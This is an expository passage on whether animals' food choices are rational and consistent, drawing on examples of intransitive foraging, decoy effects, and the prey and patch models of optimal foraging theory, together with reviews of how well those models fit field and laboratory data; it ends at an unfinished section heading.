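The forager picks B over A, C over B, and A over C, which violates transitivity. It also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding B to a menu of A and C makes it switch from A to C.

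The circle arises because eating takes time, and the value of that time depends on what else there is to eat. When B is available, each unit of time is worth 1.6 units of energy, because the forager could gain that much by eating B. In the time it takes to eat A, the forager could gain 32 units from B, but A provides only 20. In the time it takes to eat C, it could gain 16 units from B, and C provides 18, so C is slightly better than B. When B is missing, the forager has no use for the time it saves by choosing C, so it should take the bigger meal, A. More generally, if a unit of time is worth r, A is better than C when 20 − 20r is more than 18 − 10r, or when r is below 0.2.

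The forager ranks the foods inconsistently only if B's absence at the start means B is less likely to turn up later. If B were equally likely to turn up either way, time would be worth about the same on every menu, and the forager would rank the foods consistently.

A forager that always takes the food with the most energy per unit of time picks C over B, B over A, and C over A, so its choices are consistent. But when only A and C are on offer, it gets 18 units of energy, while the inconsistent forager gets 20. In this environment, selection against wasting food would favor the inconsistent forager.

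The forager's circular preferences also don't make it an easy target for a money pump. It prefers B to A because B is a lasting supply of food, but a trader who offers a single portion of B is offering a different option, worth only 8 units. If the forager understands that it will get one portion of whatever it accepts and nothing afterwards, it will rank A first, C second and B last, and refuse to trade in a circle.

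### Options kept in reserve

An option that an animal doesn't choose now can still affect which choice is best, because the animal may need it later. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found circular choices in a model where an unchosen option insures the animal against a run of bad luck. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, explain this with the example of a feeding place that is dangerous but has plenty of food. A well-fed animal should avoid it, but can turn to it if its reserves run low. Without that fallback, the animal may have to take more risks earlier to keep its reserves up.

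A small example shows how this can produce a circle. Suppose an animal must find one meal within two days, and can stay safely in its shelter once it has eaten. Each day it can try one of three places:

- The bushes are safe, but it has only a 30% chance of finding a meal there.
- In the meadow it has a 10% chance of being killed. If it survives, it has a 70% chance of finding a meal.
- On the shore it has a 12% chance of being killed. If it survives, it always finds a meal.

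If the animal is still hungry on the second day, its chance of survival is 30% in the bushes, 63% in the meadow and 88% on the shore, so it goes to the best of these that is available. On the first day it has to take this into account. With only the bushes and the shore available, for example, starting in the bushes gives it a survival chance of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.88, or about 92%. The same calculation for each menu gives:

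| Places available | Best first choice | Chance of survival | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushes and meadow | Meadow | 80% | Bushes 74% |
| Bushes and shore | Bushes | 92% | Shore 88% |
| Meadow and shore | Shore | 88% | Meadow 87% |
| All three | Bushes | 92% | Shore 88%, meadow 87% |

The animal prefers the meadow to the bushes, the bushes to the shore, and the shore to the meadow. When only the meadow and the bushes are available, it avoids the bushes, but adding the shore makes it start in the bushes. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not make an existing one be chosen more often. The biologist Peter Trimmer showed in 2013 that optimal behavior can violate regularity, so even an option that an animal never takes in its current condition can be relevant to its decision.

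These results depend on options lasting long enough for the animal to count on them. Fawcett and colleagues note that if today's options had no bearing on tomorrow's, the presence of one option would not change the value of another. A model by Waksberg and colleagues considered only a restricted set of decision rules, none of which took the animal's energy reserves into account. The best rule was not among them, so the model only seemed to show that irregular choice could be the best strategy even when current options have no bearing on future ones.

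### Inconsistency from noisy estimates

In the models above, the menu contains information about the future. It can also help a chooser judge the options themselves.

An 83% chance of $12 is worth $9.96 on average, and a 67% chance of $15 is worth $10.05, so it is hard to tell which gamble is better without a calculator. A third option can serve as a decoy if it has both a lower probability and a lower payoff than one of these gambles. A 78% chance of $10 is a decoy for the first gamble, and a 62% chance of $13 is a decoy for the second. In an experiment with gambles like these, people tended to favor the gamble that beat the decoy on both measures, and in about 20% of the paired problems they changed their choice to follow the decoy.

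Psychologists have often treated such reversals as evidence that people do not maximize value. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue that we should expect these reversals from a maximizer who makes mistakes in arithmetic. Their model estimates each gamble's expected value and compares the gambles' probabilities and payoffs to see which are larger, both with some error. It then chooses the gamble with the highest expected value given these estimates and comparisons.

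The comparisons with the decoy are useful because, when you are unsure how good a gamble is, learning that it beats another one on both probability and payoff is a reason to think better of it. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is 1/2 on average, but the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

Howes and colleagues show that their model earns more than one that relies on noisy calculation alone. It also reproduces the experimental results, producing reversals only in the three conditions where people showed them. The evidence is less clear for decoys that people can see but not choose, because earlier experiments gave conflicting results and the model matches only some of them.

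This kind of inconsistency should shrink as an agent gets better at calculating, because the comparisons add nothing once it knows the exact values. The foragers above already calculate perfectly, so more competence would not make their choices more consistent.

### Rules that misfire in a new environment

Selection can also produce plain mistakes, because it favors rules that do well on average in the situations an animal usually meets. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer point out that several rules may work well in the environment where they evolved but perform very differently in a laboratory.

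The forager with three foods could easily make such a mistake. Suppose it inherits a rule to choose B over A, which evolved because B was always a lasting supply. An experimenter then offers it one portion of each, takes away the one it doesn't choose, and gives it nothing more for 20 units of time. The forager takes B and gets 8 units of energy when it could have had 20. This choice is a real loss, although the rule behind it was the best one available in the wild.

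Fawcett and colleagues think many apparent biases come from rules that evolved in environments where conditions change but tend to persist for a while. If a period of plentiful food has a 10% chance of ending each day, it lasts ten days on average, so today's food supply is a good guide to tomorrow's. An experimenter who shuffles the trials removes this connection, but the animal may still behave as if it were there.

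Evolutionary simulations suggest how one such bias could arise. Some animals prefer a food they learned about when hungry, even if another is just as profitable. In the simulations, this preference helps if conditions change slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between the two, and the animal can't tell directly which conditions it is in. Hunger is then a sign of poor conditions, when choosing the right food matters most, so an animal that learns more strongly from what it eats when hungry will tend to choose correctly in those conditions.

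Small details of the environment can determine whether a rule is a good one. Many animals match, which means they divide their visits between food sources so that the same fraction of visits yields food at each. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, found that whether matching is optimal depends on how the food replenishes. Matching can be the best policy when a source yields less the more often the animal visits it, but these diminishing returns are not enough on their own. An observer therefore can't tell whether a matching animal is maximizing anything without knowing how its food replenishes.

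Huneman and Martens note that selection may favor a rule that is quick and easy to use over one that never breaks an axiom, as long as the quick rule fails rarely enough in the animal's usual environment.

These explanations are too easy to invent, because someone can imagine a past environment in which almost any mistake would have been useful. Fawcett and colleagues therefore suggest ways to test them. If the biases come from adapting to changing environments, many of them should be stronger in animals that eat fruit or nectar, which appear and disappear, than in animals that graze on grass. Researchers could also expose groups of animals to different rates of change, or breed fruit flies for many generations under different rates, and see whether different biases appear.

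Honeybees, starlings and various mammals react to a food differently if they are used to something better or worse, but experimenters have not found this in goldfish, toads or pigeons. The difference could reflect how these animals live, or just their ancestry.

### Describing options by their consequences

The well-informed foragers may only appear inconsistent when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis praised the three-food paper but did not find its results surprising. He said the choices seem to break the axioms only because there are really more than three options.

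Huneman and Martens develop this reply with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept. He then adds that you could also have some cocaine, and you decide to stay at home. The added option made you switch from tea to staying home, but your choices are not inconsistent, because you learned something about your host that changed what you expect tea at his house to be like.

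The same is true of food C. When B is available, choosing C means getting C and then two portions of B, for a total of 34 units. When B is missing, it means getting C and then nothing, for a total of 18. If we describe the options by what they lead to, the forager has one ranking:

1. C, then B twice (34)
2. B four times (32)
3. A (20)
4. C, then nothing (18)

The animal takes the highest-ranked option available on every menu. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues that apparent violations of rationality in experiments can come from differences in the animal's condition.

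This lets us keep the claim that the forager maximizes something. That claim is more substantial than Shah's point that some utility function fits any behavior, because we fixed energy as the currency in advance. If the forager ate B four times when C was on offer, it would get 32 units instead of 34, and we would have to conclude that it doesn't maximize energy.

This makes consistency tests much less informative. Someone who records only the menus and the forager's choices will find that the choices form a circle and may conclude that the forager has no utility function. To learn otherwise, they would need to know how long each food takes to eat and how likely it is to vanish or reappear. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of someone who prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple. You still can't tell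 whether they should prefer the orange to the apple, because each fruit takes a different time to eat.

We may also be tempted to explain away every inconsistency. If an animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, we can always suppose that it expected some later event that would make these choices sensible. We can't tell from menu choices alone whether an animal is maximizing with complicated expectations or is muddled.

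A better test is to keep the menu the same and change what food the animal has learned to expect afterward. Offered A and C, a maximizer should take A if it expects no more food for a long time, but C if it expects B to arrive by the time it finishes C. Tanya Latty, a behavioral ecologist who has found that slime molds violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, suggested a similar experiment in which animals would learn to forage for foods that differ in how likely they are to disappear and return.

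*Irrational choice and the value of information* defends models that assume optimal behavior on the grounds that their failures show researchers how to improve them. On this view, the models describe what selection has designed an animal to achieve, not how it chooses. This defense seems reasonable as long as researchers test each improved model on new behavior. If they only adjust it to fit the last failure, their claim is again just that any behavior maximizes something.

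### When individuals share their luck

Redescription works less well when many animals depend on the same chance event. Huneman and Martens discuss a case from the philosopher Samir Okasha in which an animal can breed at either of two sites, with an even chance at each of leaving nine offspring or one. At the first site, the outcome is independent for each animal, as it might be if the danger is a predator. At the second, it depends on the weather, so all the animals there have the same luck.

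An individual faces the same odds in both places, but selection favors breeding in the first. A large lineage there grows about fivefold every year, because good and bad luck average out across its members. A lineage in the second place grows ninefold in a good year and stays the same size in a bad one. After one good year and one bad year, it is 9 times its original size, while the lineage in the first place is about 25 times its original size.

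No utility function that depends only on an animal's own number of offspring can account for this preference, since both options give the same odds. If all the risks are shared, we can still rank the options correctly by using the logarithm of the number of offspring as the utility, but this doesn't work if only some are. We could instead measure success relative to the rest of the population, but then an animal would have to adjust its behavior to how many others were taking the same risk. Huneman and Martens think this is unlikely, and conclude that we shouldn't assume such animals maximize fitness.

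Natural selection can even favor choosing at random when individuals share the same luck. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* describes animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. When it is sunny, which is 75% of the time, only nests in the valley succeed. When it rains, the valley floods and only nests on the plateau succeed. An individual gives its young the best chance by nesting in the valley, but a lineage whose members all nest there dies out the first time it rains.

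Suppose each successful nest produces four young, the parents die after breeding, and three breeding seasons out of four are sunny. Over those four seasons, a large lineage that splits evenly between the two sites becomes 16 times as big. One that puts three quarters of its nests in the valley becomes 27 times as big, and no other split does better. If the animals can't coordinate, they can still produce this split by each choosing the valley with a probability of 75%.

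An expected-utility maximizer would never strictly prefer this kind of lottery to both sites, because the lottery's expected utility lies between theirs. We can describe the lineage as maximizing its long-run growth, but the individual animals choose where to nest, and a quarter of them choose the site where their own young will probably die.

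## How well optimal foraging models predict what animals do

An optimal foraging model specifies what an animal maximizes, which decision it controls and what limits it. Researchers have tested two of these models far more than the others. The prey model predicts which foods an animal will accept, and the patch model predicts how long it will stay in a patch of food. As Stephens explained in *Foraging Theory* (1990), both assume that the animal maximizes its long-term average rate of net energy gain. Both also assume that the animal already knows how rich its habitat is and immediately recognizes each kind of prey or patch it meets.

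### Which prey to take

Suppose a bird meets prey one at a time, at random, and can't search while it is eating. The better prey is worth 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to handle, so it yields 2 units per second of handling. The poorer prey is worth 4 units and takes 4 seconds, so it yields 1. The bird should always take the better prey, but should it take the poorer prey too?

Let λ be the number of better prey it meets per second of search. If it eats nothing else, each second of search brings in 10λ units and adds 5λ seconds of handling, so its overall rate is

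R = 10λ / (1 + 5λ).

While it handles a poorer item, the bird gains 1 unit per second. This raises its average if R is below 1 and lowers it if R is above 1. R equals 1 when λ is 0.2, so the bird should drop the poorer prey once it meets the better prey more than once per 5 seconds of search. In general, an animal should include the poorer prey only if

e₂/h₂ > λ₁e₁ / (1 + λ₁h₁),

where e is the energy in an item, h is its handling time, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the better and poorer prey.

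If the bird meets a poorer item once per 5 seconds of search, its intake in units per second is:

| Better prey met | Takes better prey only | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 10 seconds of search | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Once per 2 seconds of search | 1.43 | 1.35 |

The condition does not depend on how common the poorer prey is. If the poorer prey in the second row became ten times as common, a bird that took both would get only 1.13 units per second, because it would spend more of its time on food that yields less per second than its average.

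The model makes four predictions:

- Animals prefer the prey with the most energy per unit of handling time.
- They become choosier when better prey is more common.
- Whether they take the poorer prey does not depend on how common it is.
- They take each type of prey either every time they meet it or never, because the comparison comes out the same way each time.

### When to leave a patch

The biologist Eric Charnov published the standard patch model, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. It applies to patches that yield less and less as the animal uses them up. Suppose an animal that has spent t seconds in a patch has gained

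g(t) = G·t/(t + a),

where G is all the energy in the patch and a is the time it takes to collect half of it. If the journey between patches takes T seconds, the animal's overall rate is

R(t) = G·t / ((t + a)(t + T)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (t + a)(t + T) = t(2t + a + T), which simplifies to t² = aT. The best patch residence time is therefore √(aT). With a = 4 and T = 9, it is 6 seconds.

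If the patch holds 100 units, the animal collects 60 of them in those 6 seconds. Including travel, that takes 15 seconds, so it averages 4 units per second. The patch is also yielding 4 units per second when the animal leaves. This illustrates Charnov's general result that a forager should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the average for the habitat. It would lose by staying longer, because the patch would then yield less than the average, and by leaving sooner, because the patch would still be yielding more.

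A longer journey between patches lowers the habitat's average rate of food intake, so the animal should stay longer in each patch. If travel takes 16 seconds instead of 9, the best stay rises from 6 seconds to 8.

Better patches can lengthen the best stay, shorten it or leave it unchanged, depending on how they are better. If every patch held 200 units, the best stay would still be 6 seconds, because G cancels out. If one patch held 200 units and the rest held 100, the animal should stay in the richer patch for about 10 seconds, since its yield would take that long to fall to 4 units per second. If every patch held 100 units but the animal could collect half in 1 second instead of 4, the best stay would be only 3 seconds. Houston, Fayet and McNamara (2025) point out in *Optimal diving* that field researchers often cite the theorem for opposite predictions about better patches, without using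 a formal model or making clear what "better" means.

### Small losses near the optimum

An animal can miss the best residence time by a wide margin and lose little food. In the example with 100 units per patch and 9 seconds of travel, different stays have these results:

| Stay in patch (seconds) | Energy per patch | Units per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.9 | 3.57 | 11% |
| 4 | 50.0 | 3.85 | 4% |
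| 6 | 60.0 | 4.00 | None |
| 9 | 69.2 | 3.85 | 4% |
| 12 | 75.0 | 3.57 | 11% |

An animal that stays in a patch for 9 seconds when the optimum is 6 overstays by 50% but loses only about 4% of its intake. Because natural selection acts on the lost food, it may do little to correct this error. A forager can therefore be very competent and still fail a test that compares its residence times with the optimum.

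Other errors reduce a forager's intake much more. *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989) analyzes a case where patches vary widely in how many prey they hold, and a forager can judge a patch by what it has caught there so far. A forager using the best strategy finds 8.07 prey per unit of time. One that also uses the rule for large patches in small ones finds 7.98, about 1% fewer, but one that ignores what it has caught finds only 4.60, or 43% fewer.

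Charnov's theorem gives the best time to leave a patch but not a way for the animal to recognize that time. A forager might leave after a fixed number of catches, after a fixed time, or after a fixed time without a catch. Green reports that the best of these three rules depends on how prey are spread. Counting catches is best if every patch holds the same number of prey, leaving after a fixed time is best if prey are scattered among patches at random, and leaving after a fixed time without a catch is best if a few patches hold most of the prey. An animal with one simple rule can therefore behave almost as if it had solved Charnov's equation, provided the rule suits its habitat.

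### The record across studies

In *Optimal foraging* (1977), Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov concluded that the available data supported the simple models "reasonably well". The quantitative evidence looked much weaker by 1986, when Stephens and the zoologist John Krebs tabulated 125 studies. Stephens reports that they found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, even though they accepted each study's own interpretation of its results.

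That figure understates how well the models do, because about 64% of the studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions. Even if all 11 fits came from the roughly 45 studies that were, the success rate would be only about a quarter.

The models' qualitative predictions have a much better record. Stephens knew of only two exceptions to the prediction that animals stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer. In one, travel time made no difference, and in the other, its effect persisted when it should have disappeared. In a 1982 study, Luc-Alain Giraldeau and Donald Kramer put piles of seeds at different distances from chipmunks' burrows, and, as predicted, the chipmunks spent longer collecting from the more distant piles. The preference for more profitable prey is almost as common. Russell Gray, a harsh critic of these models, found it in more than 75% of the relevant studies.

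Gray dismissed that prediction as trivially obvious. The ecologist Thomas Schoener replied that it had not been obvious to ecologists before the theory, since they were still arguing about whether animals were selective at all. Schoener has a point about the history, but a new prediction can still fail to distinguish rate maximization from other explanations.

The prey model's more distinctive predictions have done worse. Tests have consistently contradicted the all-or-nothing rule, and they give mixed results on whether an animal ignores how common the poorer prey is. Stephens was not discouraged, because theorists had shown that the model no longer predicts the all-or-nothing rule if an animal's choices vary even slightly from one moment to the next. By contrast, any model in which animals maximize their rate of gain predicts longer stays after longer journeys.

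Stephens concluded from this record only that foragers tend to choose options that give them more food in less time. He had once argued strongly for rate maximization but abandoned it, partly because it implies that animals are indifferent between a steady food supply and a variable one with the same average, and experiments show that they are not.

A failed prediction also doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, found that at least some bird studies violated virtually every assumption he examined. For example, if the food in a patch doesn't run down as the model assumes, a bird could maximize its intake and still leave at a different time than the model predicts.

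### Great tits at a conveyor belt

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, used a moving belt to offer five captive great tits profitable and unprofitable prey, both made from mealworms. The belt let the experimenters control how often a bird met each kind, as the prey model requires. The birds took either kind when both came by rarely, but when profitable prey came by more often, they ignored the unprofitable prey, however common it was.

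This result is impressive because a bird that simply ate whatever it saw most of would have behaved differently. But the model also predicts that birds become choosy in a single step, and these birds did not. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were spending some time sampling both kinds of prey to find out how common and profitable each one was. The model assumes that a bird already knows this and so has no reason to sample.

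Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the test with prey in random order, because the birds in some earlier experiments might have learned the order. They tested the birds at four encounter rates, some below the critical rate at which the birds should drop the poorer prey and some above it.

The birds took the more profitable prey in 95% of cases. Below the critical rate, the model predicts that they would also take every poorer item, and in 77% of cases their behavior did not differ statistically from that prediction. Above the critical rate, it predicts that they would take no poorer items. In 67% of cases they took significantly fewer than all of the poorer items, but they never gave them up completely. The birds therefore responded to the abundance of better food in the predicted direction, but again did not follow the all-or-nothing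 rule.

Great tits also need time to adjust when conditions change. Getty and Krebs's *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey* tested them with prey that was hard to see. A model that allowed for this predicted that the birds should attack some but not all of the items they noticed. When the experimenters changed how common the prey was, the birds changed their attack rate in the predicted direction, but only after a delay. Their behavior suited the average conditions over several hours, including part of the previous day. This would be sensible if conditions usually changed slowly, but a model fitted to current conditions will therefore mispredict the birds' next choices.

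### Diet choice outside the laboratory

*Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey*, by Lima, Mitchell and Roth, says that the prey model has a good record in controlled experiments but has been harder to apply in the field. It cites a 2001 review by Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen, which found that the model explains at least the basics of diet choice in many predators, but does poorly when the prey can move around and better when the food is something like seeds or clams.

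Lima and colleagues suggest a reason. In the standard model, how often predators attack a type of prey doesn't affect how easy it is to catch. Real prey become more watchful when predators concentrate on them, so a predator that always hunts the most profitable type makes that type harder to catch. In their models, predators usually do better with a broader diet than the standard theory predicts. When the two types live in mixed groups, the best strategy is often to attack each type some of the time, contrary to the all-or-nothing rule. A predator that does this is still maximizing its energy intake, given how the prey respond.

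Field studies of diet are also hard to interpret, because what an animal eats depends on which foods it encounters as well as which it accepts. The animal can influence what it encounters by where it goes and looks. Stephens therefore doubted that biologists could learn much about animals' choices from their stomach contents, and recommended watching the animals forage.

An influential study of redshanks, wading birds that feed on worms in coastal mud, shows that watching animals forage does not remove every difficulty. John Goss-Custard watched redshanks at 16 sites in southern England and South Wales between 1969 and 1972. He reported in 1977 that they did not often take small worms except where large ones were scarce, which maximized their intake in his simulations. He also found that how readily captive redshanks took small prey depended on how much large prey was available.

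Almost fifty years later, Goss-Custard, Whitt and two colleagues reanalyzed the field data in *Foraging by Common Redshanks Tringa totanus on the Polychaete Worms Hediste diversicolor* (2026). They split the original 16 site averages into 107 daily averages to allow for the season, the tide and the temperature. Without these adjustments they found the old pattern again, but with them it reversed, and birds that got more food from large worms also took more small ones.

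The original model also treated two species of worm as one food supply. Redshanks ate faster where the first species was common, but more slowly where the second was. The second species preys on the first, and Goss-Custard and colleagues suspect that it drives the first deeper into the mud, out of the birds' reach. They had planned to correct the model and rerun the test, but gave up because the model's basic assumptions were false. They now call the 1977 test "spuriously successful". Redshanks may still maximize their intake, but the reanalysis shows that the best-known evidence from these birds can't establish whether they do.

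The prey model predicts that birds will accept a wider range of food if competition makes good prey harder to find. In a recent experiment, *Individual repeatability in dietary specialisation across years and competitive regimes*, Pokriefke, Keller and colleagues changed the number of nest boxes in a forest near Munich to vary competition among wild blue tits and great tits, and identified the birds' prey from DNA in their droppings. Unexpectedly, competition had no clear effect on how much the birds specialized in preferred prey, although individual birds differed consistently in their specialization from one year to the next.

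This is a weak test of the model, because "preferred" prey meant prey that the birds ate more often than its abundance would suggest, and nobody measured how much energy it yielded per second of handling. But the consistent differences between birds suggest that a single optimal diet for the average tit would leave out something that matters for predicting what any particular tit eats.

### How long animals stay

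The patch model also had an early success with great tits. Richard Cowie put birds in an Oxford aviary with artificial patches of food and varied the travel time between them. According to Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, the birds stayed longer in each patch when travel took longer, and their average stays agreed well with the model's predictions once Cowie allowed for the difference in how much energy the birds used when traveling and feeding.

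Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, classified the same experiment as not matching the prediction, because the birds stayed too long more often than they left too early. Both descriptions can be right, since an average can be close to the prediction even when most of the errors are in one direction.

Nonacs surveyed quantitative tests of the theorem and could score 26 of them. In 23, the animals missed the predicted optimum. They stayed too long in 19 of those, left too early in 2, and erred about equally in both directions in the other 2. Seven further studies contradicted the theorem in some way, but he couldn't work out whether the animals had stayed too long or not long enough. If we divide the 26 scored studies by where they took place, we get:

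| Setting | Matched prediction | Stayed too long | Left too early | Both about equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field (8 studies) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Captivity (18 studies) | 1 | 15 | 0 | 2 |

The theorem did no better in captivity, even though experimenters there can control the food and the travel time. Eight field studies are too few to say whether wild animals really come closer to the optimum, and Nonacs did not check the calculations in the original studies.

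The direction of the errors is harder to dismiss than their number, because imprecise behavior alone would not produce such a lopsided result. If animals were equally likely to err either way, and the studies were independent, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 2 would occur about once in 4,500 surveys. Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something important, such as predators or the animal's own energy reserves.

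The errors varied greatly in size. Bluegill sunfish stayed between 4% and 157% too long on average, depending on the conditions. For the example patch with its 6-second optimum, staying 4% too long would reduce the animal's intake by less than 0.1%, while staying 157% too long would reduce it by about 19%. Some fruit flies stayed in trees up to 25 times as long as predicted. A count of hits and misses treats all of these as the same kind of failure, even though a bluegill that stayed 4% too long would have gained almost nothing by leaving on time.

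The clearest quantitative success came from a 1994 laboratory study of starlings, in which 11 of 12 birds stayed as long as predicted. The two successes in the field were with bumblebees and hummingbirds, although the prediction for the bumblebees was a range of values, which is easier to match than a single number. Pyke argues that energy gained per unit of time is a particularly reasonable currency for animals that drink nectar, because nectar provides little besides energy. The rest of the evidence from nectar feeders is mixed. Queens of another bumblebee species left slightly sooner than predicted, though the difference was not statistically significant, and bats at artificial flowers stayed longer than predicted.

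### Divers that leave while the food is good

Diving animals can break Charnov's rule because they are maximizing their food intake. A penguin has to surface to breathe, and each extra minute underwater adds more recovery time than the minute before, because an animal takes up oxygen more slowly as its stores fill.

Houston and colleagues therefore replace Charnov's condition with a new one. Let g′ be the current rate of gain, s′ the extra surface time that the diver will need for each extra second underwater, and R the best average rate it can achieve in the habitat. The diver should leave when

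g′ / (1 + s′) = R.

If an extra second of feeding requires another second of rest, the diver should count only half of what it catches in that second.

In one of their examples, a diver spends 50 seconds traveling on each dive and catches food at a constant rate. If it feeds for 50 seconds, it needs 21 seconds at the surface and spends 41% of its time feeding. If it feeds for 100 seconds, it needs 55 seconds at the surface, and the share rises to 49%. If it feeds for 150 seconds, it needs 142 seconds at the surface, and the share falls to 44%. The best feeding time is about 100 seconds, so the diver should leave while it is still catching food at about twice its overall average rate. Under Charnov's original rule, it would never leave, because its catch rate never declines.

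In an earlier study of Adélie penguins that Houston and colleagues cite, the birds' rate of gain was still rising when they stopped feeding in 20% of dives, falling in 69%, and constant in 6%. A biologist who applied Charnov's rule to the dives with rising gains would conclude that the penguins had left too early. Houston and colleagues show that leaving then can be optimal, although they don't establish that these penguins left at the best moment.

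The same analysis predicts how deep an animal should dive. If food is easiest to catch at a certain depth and scarcer above and below it, the animal should feed somewhat above that depth, because spending less time on travel and recovery makes up for the poorer catch. A model that ignored breathing would predict too deep a dive.

### Human foragers

In 1982, the anthropologists Kristen Hawkes, Kim Hill and James O'Connell also tested the prey model on people, the Ache hunter-gatherers of eastern Paraguay. The foods that the Ache collected generally gave them more calories per hour of handling than they averaged over a whole foraging trip, as the model predicts. Researchers later found that Ache men hunted even when they could have obtained more calories from palm starch, so calories alone could not explain how the men spent their time.

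Studies of how people move between patches have also been encouraging. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* (Schlender, Rieger and Eggert, 2025) cites research in which mushroom collectors' GPS tracks fitted the marginal value theorem well, and other work in which hunter-gatherers' decisions to move followed their shared sense of how depleted an area was.

In their own study, Schlender and colleagues applied the theorem to a German supermarket. They treated the shop as a patch and the money spent as the gain, and interviewed 61 shoppers about their trips. Under the theorem, shoppers should gain less from each additional minute, and those who had traveled farther should stay longer. The researchers fitted a curve that rises toward a ceiling and found that the data generally agreed with the model, although too few people had stayed long enough to show where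 the ceiling was.

Schlender and colleagues assumed that each shopper's stay was optimal and used that assumption to fit the curve, so the fit can't be used to test whether the shoppers were maximizing anything. A test would require measuring the gains independently, calculating the best length of stay, and comparing it with the actual one. A similar pattern could also arise simply because people with longer shopping lists spend more money and take more time.

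### From feeding to a single utility function

A close quantitative match, like the one found in starlings, supports the claim that a simple utility function can predict new choices within a domain. The common finding that animals stay longer after longer journeys is weaker evidence, because it fits both rate maximization and many rough rules that favor more food in less time.

These failed predictions don't refute the weaker claim that the animal's behavior fits the maximization of something, because a bluegill that stays in a patch longer than would maximize its energy intake might still be maximizing some mixture of food and safety. Only new observations could show whether that mixture predicts anything.

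Even perfect success in these tests would be weak evidence for the global claim, because researchers usually choose a separate currency for each activity. The biologist Geoffrey Parker applied the same reasoning to mating dung flies, treating a female as the patch and copulation time as the stay, and found that males left about 14% earlier than the optimum. A male fly could time both his meals and his matings perfectly and still trade one against the other inconsistently, like the hospital whose two departments put different prices on a life. An experimenter could detect this only by making him choose between food and mates at several rates of exchange.

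## Why foragers miss the predicted optimum

Most animals in quantitative tests stay in a patch of food longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. They may be maximizing something other than food, settling for a stay that is good enough, or getting by on a simple rule without calculating the best time to leave. If biologists are merely wrong about what the animals maximize, the animals could still be the maximizers that the coherence argument leads us to expect.

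### Danger and reserves

Nonacs explored the idea of a wrong currency with a simulated forager that can starve or be eaten. Each patch has 20 hiding places, of which 12, 8 or 4 contain prey. At each time step the forager uses 1 unit of energy and searches one hiding place at random. Each prey item gives it 5 units. It can store up to 50 units and dies if it runs out. A patch with four prey left yields 5 × 4/20 = 1 unit per step on average, just enough to replace the energy the forager uses.

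Predators lie in wait in some of the patches. The longer a forager has survived in a patch, the less likely it is that a predator is hiding there, so its risk of death in step t is

p(t) = 0.1 × e^(−0.2(t − 1)).

A forager's risk of dying is 10% in its first step in a patch, 4.5% in the fifth and 1.7% in the tenth. Moving to another patch uses an extra unit of energy and carries a 5% risk of death. A forager that has spent nine steps in a patch has a 1.7% chance of dying if it stays for one more. If it moves, it has a 14.5% chance of dying by the end of its first step in the new patch, so it may do better to stay even when there is little left to eat.

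Nonacs found the best policy by stochastic dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of the forager's time. For the last step, the program works out whether staying or leaving is better for every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and danger. It uses those answers to solve the step before, and so on for 250 steps, by which point the best choices no longer depend on how far away the end is. Nonacs then simulated 20,000 foragers that followed this policy and compared them with foragers that followed the marginal value theorem. He did this for animals that only need to survive, animals that also collect food for their young, and animals that look for mates while they feed. As a percentage of what the best policy achieved, the theorem's followers achieved:

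| Danger | Survival | Food for young | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators lie in wait, and travel is risky | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| Risk in a patch never falls, and travel is risky | 78% | 96% | 84% |
| Risk in a patch never falls, and travel adds none | 98% | 99% | 91% |

In every scenario, the best policy was to stay in a patch longer than the theorem predicts. The overall level of danger mattered less than whether the forager could reduce it by staying put. When Nonacs added a refuge with no food and no predators, foragers threatened by hidden predators spent only 0.5% of their time there, because a patch they had occupied for a while was already fairly safe. When the risk was the same at every step and travel added no risk, foragers spent 48% of their time in the refuge. He suggested that desert rodents might therefore search each patch more thoroughly when avoiding rattlesnakes, which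 lie in wait, than when avoiding owls.

The simulation shows that danger can make long stays worthwhile, but not that it caused the long stays in the studies Nonacs surveyed. He did not calculate how long any of those animals should have stayed. Most of them lived in captivity, safe from predators, so if danger explains their long stays, they must have inherited their caution or learned it elsewhere. Danger can also shorten stays. In experiments by the ecologist Joel Brown, kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used patches less when the risk of predation was higher. Unless we know how the predators hunt, we can use danger to explain either a stay that is too long or one that is too short.

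One pattern in the survey does fit the simulation, in which animals that are feeding young lose much less by following the theorem. Animals stayed too long in 18 of the 21 scored studies that Nonacs classed as being about survival, and in only one of the four scored studies of animals likely to have young. But four studies are very few, and three of them were of bumblebees or hummingbirds, so the animals' food could also explain the difference.

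### Settling for enough

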